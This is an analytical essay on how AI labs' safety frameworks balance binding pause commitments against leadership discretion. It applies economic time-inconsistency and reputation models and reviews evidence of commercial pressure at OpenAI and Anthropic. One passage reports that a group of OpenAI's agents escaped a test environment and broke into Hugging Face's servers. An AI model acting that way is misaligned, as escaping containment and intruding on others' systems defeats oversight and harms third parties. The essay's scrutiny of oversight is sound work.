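# Binding Rules and Leadership Discretion When an AI Lab's Capabilities Jump

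## What AI labs promise in advance and who decides when a promise does not fit

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out, before a model exists, what it will do if that model proves dangerously capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are examples. Such a policy binds the company's leaders on some decisions and leaves others to them. Anyone who writes or judges a framework has to consider how many decisions it should leave to leaders, a question OpenAI faced in August 2026.

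On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's only instruction for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, and it had not settled in advance whether the halt covered a model that only might have reached Critical, or which kinds of work counted as development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet newly tightened security controls and let other work continue. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's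 release as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier AI safety policy is, at its core, a lab's promise to bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) called this an if-then commitment in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September and OpenAI followed in December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve.

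OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests, which the company runs before releasing a model. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may be dangerous. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower checks by human experts or outside evaluators.

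The lab then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework is concerned with "severe" harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

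When a model crosses a threshold, the lab must show that its safeguards work. OpenAI's staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and estimate the risk that remains. They consider both a malicious user and a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

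If the safeguards are missing, the lab is supposed to pause, which means halting training, internal use or release until it has met stated conditions. Anthropic's first policy made a broad promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, also covered the case where a model needed the next set of safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels, which gives considerable discretion to whoever decides what is acceptable.

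Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote detailed requirements for the levels they expected to reach soon and left the top ones for later. Anthropic defined the second and third of its AI Safety Levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined. It reasonably explained that the right safeguards are hard to specify for models several generations away. OpenAI's framework had the same gap at its Critical level, and the company wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. This approach works only if a lab can write the missing rules before its models need them.

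Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated, and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In doubtful cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document of May 2026 written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes cases in which OpenAI also treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. This caution is sensible where the next set of safeguards exists, but there was no such set for the Critical threshold.

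### How fast the models move

A rapid capability jump occurs when models improve, over days to months, faster than a lab can rewrite its rules and safeguards. Cybersecurity in 2026 is an example. In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in this area. About seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the next threshold, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The formal designation came 25 days after the first public warning. The framework in force throughout this period dated from April 2025.

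The tests also became outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI tried to define how fast is too fast for AI self-improvement. One of its markers for Critical is an improvement the size of a model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is one such improvement every four weeks for several months. It warned that its oversight practices might no longer be enough to identify and address new risks at that rate. A board that meets quarterly would have about three new model generations to consider at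 each meeting.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) approves or rejects the recommendation and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can act without the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

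OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives and can review their decisions and demand information. Under the 2025 framework, the board may reverse a decision. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and the committee can require extra precautions or stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and that its requests for more data had delayed models at other times. The dates and reasons are not public. The group also points out that the members serve part-time, that it found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff, and that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board.

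OpenAI has since required more safety reviews. A model now needs one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. But OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones must be reviewed.

Anthropic divides the work differently. Its policy commits the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry it out. The board of directors oversees management, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic designed the trust so that its five trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and planned for them to elect a majority of the directors within four years. In April 2026 Anthropic widened the trust's role. The trustees now receive regular briefings and can request an outside review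 of the company's Risk Reports, which are its published assessments of how dangerous its models are. They also approve the choice of reviewers. The trust's powers all concern people and information, and affect decisions about particular models only indirectly.

### From rule to discretion

Precommitment means deciding now what one will do later, in a way that makes a change of mind impossible or subject to a penalty. Discretion means that leaders are free to choose what they judge best when the situation arises. These are the ends of a scale, and every lab falls between them. Under a pure rule, a test score would automatically trigger a consequence. OpenAI's order to halt at Critical looks close to that, but people decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and when the new safeguards are good enough to lift the halt.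 A lab with pure discretion would have no published policy. Most of what the labs have written takes one of four forms between these extremes.

A minimum standard requires certain precautions and leaves anything further to leaders' discretion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the baseline legal requirements, and the company uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The difference matters when money is at stake, because Not For Private Gain notes that a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties in California, while the requirement to halt at Critical appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry.

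Other provisions, called escape clauses, let a lab suspend a rule under conditions it has stated beforehand. For example, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other things, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. The effect of such a clause depends on how hard its conditions are to meet and who checks them.

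A lab that delegates leaves the decision open but gives it to a person or body whose incentives differ from its executives'. OpenAI's advisory group hardly qualifies, since the executives appoint it and can overrule it. The nonprofit's committee comes closer because its members answer to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity and are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety.

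The lightest of the four is a duty to explain, which lets leaders depart from a plan as long as they give their reasons. OpenAI must publish any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must address any gap between the precautions the company takes and those it recommends for the industry. A duty to explain restrains leaders only if someone reads the explanation and can impose consequences for a bad reason. Because models are advancing so quickly in 2026, the explanation may also come after the decision has had its effect.

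### Two ways to go wrong

Choosing a point on this scale means weighing two possible errors. The first is that the danger described in the framework arrives, the promised response is burdensome, and leaders find a reason not to carry it out. The second is that a rule requires the wrong action, or fails to require the right one, in a case its writers did not foresee. Tighter rules make the first error less likely and the second more likely.

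Within a year of the first frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* criticised thresholds that relied on vague phrases such as a "substantial increase" in risk. Safeguards cost money, so a developer that does not follow the spirit of its policy has an incentive to exploit the vagueness. The federation wanted numerical thresholds where possible, but warned that developers with precise thresholds might follow checklists that soon go out of date and stop using their judgement about what is dangerous.

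OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 can support either worry. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards for Astra "at the moment of need", when the framework had called for standards set beforehand. If OpenAI read the order to halt narrowly to avoid the losses from stopping all development, it gave way to pressure. But a full stop could also have blocked the research that OpenAI needed to write the missing standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments ahead of other work, and some of that safety and alignment work consists of training and testing the model itself.

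## Which decisions leaders will be tempted to reverse

Leaders may abandon a promise under pressure, as OpenAI's leaders may have done in August 2026. In the 1970s, economists found another reason leaders break promises, which affects even those who are honest, well informed and calm. Their examples were governments and central banks, but the same reasoning shows which promises an AI lab's leaders will want to break when the time comes to keep them.

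### Why a good plan can stop looking good

The survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes an objection that supporters of fixed rules for economic policy had trouble answering until 1977. Officials who are free to choose can always adopt a desirable policy, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) answered the objection in *Rules Rather than Discretion* by imagining a government that wants exactly what society wants and knows the size and timing of its policies' effects. Such a government still gets worse results by picking the best action at each moment than by following a suitable rule, and its officials need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest.

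Suppose that nobody should live on a certain flood plain, but that if people do build houses there, the government should protect them with costly dams and levees. The government announces that it won't build any. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will make sense. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building houses on the plain would have avoided the expense.

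Patents raise the same difficulty. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once an invention exists, society does best if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided each case at that point would refuse the patent. Inventors would expect this and do less research. Hardly anyone recommends deciding patents this way, and economists instead ask how long a patent should last.

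This is time inconsistency, in which a planner no longer prefers the plan that was best when it was made once it is time to carry it out. The promise was useful because it influenced what people did beforehand. By the time the government has to act, people have already made their decisions, and a government that looks only at the present situation gives that influence no weight.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and hard to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A lab could hardly copy that, because its models can cross a new threshold within months, and a two-year delay would stop it from correcting a bad rule as well as from abandoning a good one.

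### The inflation model

Kydland and Prescott also used inflation as an example, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) develops it more fully. The algebra is shorter here because this version replaces Barro and Gordon's unemployment rate with output.

Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect when they agree on wages and prices. Output exceeds its normal level, by an amount y, only when inflation is higher than people expected:

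y = π − πᵉ

The central bank dislikes inflation. It would also like output to exceed the normal level by k, because taxes and other distortions lead people to work and produce less than would be best for society. It tries to minimise the loss

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

where λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. Society's loss is the same, so the bank has no private aim.

If the bank can bind itself to zero inflation, people expect zero and output stays normal. The loss is ½λk², which comes to 2 when λ = 1 and k = 2.

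Now let the bank choose inflation after people have formed their expectations. It takes πᵉ as fixed and sets the derivative of the loss with respect to π equal to zero:

π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, which gives π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ)

If people still expect zero, the bank's best choice is inflation of 1. Output rises by 1, and the loss falls from 2 to 1. This is the temptation, and people who understand the bank's position will see it coming. If they expect inflation of 1, however, the bank prefers 1.5, and if they expect 1.5 it prefers 1.75. Expectations settle only at the point where the bank no longer wants to exceed them. Setting π equal to πᵉ in the formula gives

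π = λk and y = 0

Inflation is 2 and output is no higher than under the promise. Everyone, including the bank, is worse off, because the loss is ½(4 + 4) = 4, twice what it would have been if the bank had been unable to choose.

The result depends on k, because a bank that was content with normal output would have no reason to create surprise inflation and would keep inflation at zero without a rule.

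### From a central bank to a lab

A lab that promises to pause when a model crosses a capability threshold is in a similar position if others plan around the promise.

| Term | Central bank | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| π | Actual inflation | Dangerous work that the lab continues when it had promised to pause |
| πᵉ | Inflation that people expect | Dangerous work that others expect it to continue |
| y | Extra output from surprise inflation | Advantage over those who relied on the pause |
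| k | Extra output that the bank wants | Advantage that the lab's leaders want |
| λ | Weight on output relative to inflation | Weight on that advantage relative to the danger |

Several parties might rely on the promise. A rival may delay its training run because it expects the lab to stop at the threshold. A government may put off legislation because the voluntary promise seems sufficient. An employee may spend a year improving a model because she trusts the company to halt if the model proves dangerous. Like an inventor without a patent, she cannot take back her work if the company breaks its promise.

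Once the rival has waited, the government has held off legislating, and the cautious employee has joined the lab, its leaders gain by proceeding. They pull ahead of the rival, face no new law, and have the employee's work. But if everyone foresees that the leaders will proceed, the rival does not wait, the government legislates or prepares for the worst, and cautious people work elsewhere. The lab then takes on the risk of proceeding without the advantage that made it attractive.

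A problem like the one on the flood plain can also arise inside the company. A sales team promises customers a new model by spring, and the finance department raises money on the expected revenue. Both assume that leaders will not cancel the launch. The more they have committed by the time the test results arrive, the more a pause would cost the company, and the more likely leaders are to go ahead with the launch. If both teams had expected from the start that leaders would pause, they would have made smaller commitments.

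### Where the comparison fails

Some pauses are equally beneficial whether or not anyone expects them. If a lab keeps a dangerous model switched off, for example, the main benefit may be that the model harms nobody. Kydland and Prescott showed that deciding afresh is just as good as following a plan when the later decision does not affect what people do earlier, or when that effect does not matter for welfare. Their argument therefore gives no reason to bind leaders to pauses of this kind.

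Leaders may also have a conflict of interest, which the economists assumed away. A chief executive who owns shares, for example, may profit from a release while other people bear most of the danger. A rule is one possible remedy. Another is to give the decision to someone with different incentives, as governments do when they appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

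Outsiders also see far less of a lab than of an economy. In the model, people can work out what the bank will do, and they soon learn what inflation was. A lab's leaders might secretly continue the forbidden work and keep their advantage for months before outsiders found out. The model's conclusion that surprises cannot benefit the bank for long would then not apply to the lab, and its leaders would be more tempted than the bank.

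A leader may also break a promise because of new information, which need not be inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting a plan's instructions depend on what happens. A lab that promises to pause until it has repaired a security flaw, and resumes work after the repair, has followed its plan. A harder case is when the tests turn out to be faulty and the model was never dangerous. If the framework does not mention faulty tests, leaders who resume work depart from its wording, but the people who wrote it would have included an exception if they had thought of it. Leaders are time-inconsistent when they foresaw the situation correctly and still prefer to depart from the plan when it arrives.

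### Changed incentives, changed beliefs and weakness

A reversal can therefore have different causes. Leaders' incentives may change because others have acted on the promise and the leaders would now gain by breaking it, even though their knowledge and aims are the same. Their beliefs may change because they have learned something that makes the promised action look wrong. Or pressure, fear or excitement may temporarily change what they want, leading to a decision they later regret.

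The economist Thomas Schelling studied such weakness in individuals. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) discusses people who know they will later want something they do not want to want. For example, someone who expects to be tempted by the late film asks for a hotel room without a television. Many of these tactics involve making the decision at a better time. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) mentions a company dining room that took lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and served people only what they had ordered.

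Delay is another tactic. Legislatures require more than one reading of a bill, and Schelling thought that such procedures mainly guard against impulses that last long enough to act on but not as long as the delay. A lab could guard against panicked decisions by making its leaders wait two weeks before lifting a pause. The wait would also give them time to check new evidence. It would do little about changed incentives, because a rival that had held back would still be behind two weeks later. It would also do little about competitive pressure that lasts for months.

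Outsiders can't easily tell which cause is at work. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Schelling reports the political theorist Jon Elster's answer that typically only one of a person's two selves plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. For Elster, this is some reason to treat the planner as the authentic self.

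That may work for a drinker who has given a friend his car keys, but it works badly for a company, because executives who want to lift a pause can plan as carefully as those who promised it, and can even rewrite the framework. A board would do better to ask what the leaders have learned since they made the promise. If they have learned nothing relevant, changed beliefs cannot explain the reversal. But leaders who want to proceed will usually find some new evidence, so someone who does not gain from the reversal should judge whether the evidence justifies it.

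Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses fits institutions. He had written about self-binding in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalled an objection from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors only ever try to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

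Seip's remark is a useful warning about safety frameworks. Founders who write one may mostly be binding their successors, and safety staff may be binding the product teams. Their willingness to accept a rule is weak evidence of its merits if the rule will mainly constrain other people. Still, a group can benefit from binding itself. In Kydland and Prescott's example, workers who control the government might accept a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because owners who feel secure save more, and the extra capital raises wages. A lab that needs the trust of employees, rivals or governments has a similar reason to limit its own freedom.

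A lab may not be able to bind itself alone. Schelling points out that a legal promise must be made to someone else, since a person who makes a promise only to himself can release himself whenever he likes. He calls such a promise a vow. A framework that a lab can amend without anyone else's consent is closer to a vow than to a contract, whatever its wording.

### When reputation can replace a rule

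A lab makes many decisions, and the people who deal with it remember how it behaved last time, which may be enough to keep it honest. In Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), a central bank that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period, during which people expect the high inflation that occurs when the bank isn't bound by a rule. The bank keeps its promise if the loss from that period, discounted because it comes later, is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

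In the earlier example, cheating reduced the bank's loss from 2 to 1, a gain of 1. In the next period, the bank's loss is 4 instead of 2, an increase of 2. If the bank counts next period's losses at a fraction q of today's, it keeps the promise as long as 2q is at least 1, so a bank with a q of 0.9 needs no rule.

In their own version, Barro and Gordon assume that the benefit of surprise inflation grows in proportion to the surprise, so one period of distrust is never enough to sustain a promise of zero inflation. The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is somewhere between zero and the discretionary rate. When q is one half, it is a third of the discretionary rate. Similarly, a lab's reputation might sustain a promise to delay a release by a month but not a promise to stop development indefinitely.

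A lab's concern for its reputation is a good argument against tight rules for routine decisions. If a lab that publishes its test results with every release left them out, people would soon notice, and the lab would need their trust again a few months later. A rule would add little and might require the wrong tests.

The argument becomes much weaker when one decision may be the last that matters. If everyone knows which period is the last, the bank will cheat in it because nobody can punish a broken promise afterward. People expect this whatever the bank does in the period before, so it has no reputation to protect then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the promise isn't credible even in the first. If the end is possible but not certain, Barro and Gordon account for the chance of it by lowering q. For example, if q is 0.9 and there is an even chance that no further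 period will follow, the effective value is 0.45, which is too low to make the bank in the example keep its promise.

A lab's leaders might come to see a decision about a particular model as the last one that matters, for instance because they believe the model will speed up the development of its successors so much that no rival can catch up. Whether or not they are right, they would then have little reason to worry about what rivals or employees think of them in two years. An executive who expects to leave soon also has less to lose from a damaged reputation.

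An unusually large prize has a similar effect. If k doubles to 4 for one period, the gain from cheating rises from 1 to 4, while the loss from distrust in the next period is still only 2. Barro and Gordon expected high inflation in wartime partly because the future counts for less then and governments need money more urgently. A capability jump could create both conditions, which would make reputation least reliable at the thresholds where the danger is greatest.

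Barro and Gordon also mention models in which reputation can survive a known end because people are unsure what the policymaker really wants. A leader might keep a costly promise so that others think he always keeps his promises. That could restrain him for most of the race, but not in the final period, when he would have nobody left to convince.

### Questions to ask about each decision

Someone who has to judge a lab's promises can take its important decisions one at a time and ask:

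1. Who will have relied on the promise by the time it falls due, and can they undo what they have done? A rival cannot recover the months it spent waiting. If nobody will have relied on the promise, time inconsistency is not the problem, and the leaders' conflicts of interest deserve more attention.
2. If the leaders learned nothing new, what would they gain on the day by proceeding? The answer should include customers, investment and the lead over rivals as well as immediate revenue.
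3. How much will the company have built on the assumption that it will not have to pause? Launch dates, supply contracts and funding rounds all make a pause more expensive.
4. Would outsiders notice if the leaders changed course, and would they notice before the advantage became permanent?
5. Will a similar decision come up again, and do the leaders believe that it will?
6. Is the pressure likely to pass within days or weeks? If so, a compulsory delay may be enough.

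Leaders will be strongly tempted to break a promise to halt development at the highest threshold. Rivals and governments may rely on the promise, the gain from proceeding is likely to be largest at that threshold, much of the work is hidden from outsiders, and the leaders may think that no comparable decision will follow. They will be much less tempted to break a promise to publish test results. The temptation is harder to judge for decisions about using a new model for research inside the company, because these decisions come up often but outsiders rarely see them. If the model is good enough at AI research, each decision to use it may also bring the lab closer to a point where its leaders no longer care about their reputation.

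## How commercial pressure has affected safety decisions at AI labs

Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that leaders who can decide later will tend to go ahead, and more so when going ahead is more profitable. OpenAI and its rivals have made enough safety decisions since 2023 to allow a comparison with this prediction. The evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from the companies or from staff who disagreed with them.

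### What a delay costs

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Much of the growth came in the five weeks after the company released GPT-5.6. Anthropic's revenue grew faster, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. A share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the company was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

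Suppose GPT-5.6 accounted for half of OpenAI's growth, or $8 billion a year. Delaying it by a month would have cost the company about $670 million in sales, and some customers might have moved to Anthropic in the meantime. The one-half share is a guess, but it gives an idea of the sums leaders have in mind when a test result is ambiguous.

Releases also follow one another quickly. GPT-5.6 came out in July, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares to Anthropic's Sonnet. A six-month test begun the day GPT-5.6 came out would still have been running when the other two launched.

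Pausing the internal use of a model also sets a lab back, even though no customer is waiting. Fortune (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that the company's AI agents complete over three days' worth of research for each day of research by its human staff. If those figures are right, OpenAI would lose most of its research output by switching the agents off.

### Compliance with the White House commitments

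In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and reporting publicly what their models could do. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Nobody could penalise a company for falling short, so its leaders had almost complete discretion over how far to comply.

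*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company received a point for an indicator only if material it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

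The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The differences between commitments were just as wide:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
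| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives both figures for weight security. They differ because Palantir has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. The top score is also less impressive than it looks, because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

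Some of the results are what one would expect if companies mainly did what was good for business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that did not.

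The companies competing hardest to build the best models had the highest scores overall, which is some evidence against the view that competition simply weakens safety. But they also had more to publish, and the commitments suited them better. Several of the other companies hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed nothing. The companies had promised public disclosure under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection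 of child sexual exploitation.

The study's main limitation as evidence of erosion is that it describes one moment. It can't show whether the companies were doing better or worse than in 2023, or whether they would have done the same things without the commitments.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to evaluate new models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a newer and more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's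 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be becoming more cautious.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had left out some of its most demanding tests. The company had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone cause harm, for instance by developing a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, less capable models. In other cases, testers examined checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. If the model changes afterwards, the results may no longer apply.

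OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The company also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models, that no standard required the specially trained versions, and that it documented its methods openly.

Automation plausibly explains part of the reduction in testing time, since software can run overnight what might take people weeks. It does not explain why OpenAI did not test specially trained versions of its newer models, which are the versions most likely to be dangerous. Testers with only a few days are also less likely to notice a problem that no automated test was designed to find. However, the account relies on anonymous sources and compares two models released about two years apart, and later models may not have needed six months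 of testing. The complaint about missing tests is therefore better evidence that safety testing has weakened than the number of days is.

### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved teams that worked on long-term risks. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. It then dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

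Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's leaders, wrote after leaving OpenAI that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". The Financial Times published its account of the shortened tests eleven months later.

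In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. That month, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, and Heidecke left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics objected that a safety team inside the research organisation would find it harder to delay a product.

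The Financial Times then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report, telling Constantin that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

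Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate areas, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a complete view, though Jain may have one if all three leaders report to her. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (quoted in CTech) and said that more capable models required more robust safeguards.

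The timing gives reason for suspicion, because the company made the change within weeks of a serious failure and while preparing to sell shares. But on 7 August, about a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI warned the public that Astra might be Critical and paused some of the work on it. The company could evidently still reach an expensive and embarrassing conclusion about its most important model, though it may have relied on tests and habits left over from the old arrangement. A year of decisions under the new arrangement would be better evidence.

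In October, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said its investigation had found more than the researchers' open letter described, but did not say what.

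Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may affect what they learn in future. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The public might never have heard about the shortened tests if employees had been unwilling to talk.

### When competition rewards safety

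Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, gains from it, and so gives its rivals a reason to copy it. His main example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

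A recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them in autumn 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

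Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that Anthropic influences other companies more when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the influence doesn't justify the acceleration. In his view, rivals who followed the company would be racing towards dangerous capabilities with inadequate precautions.

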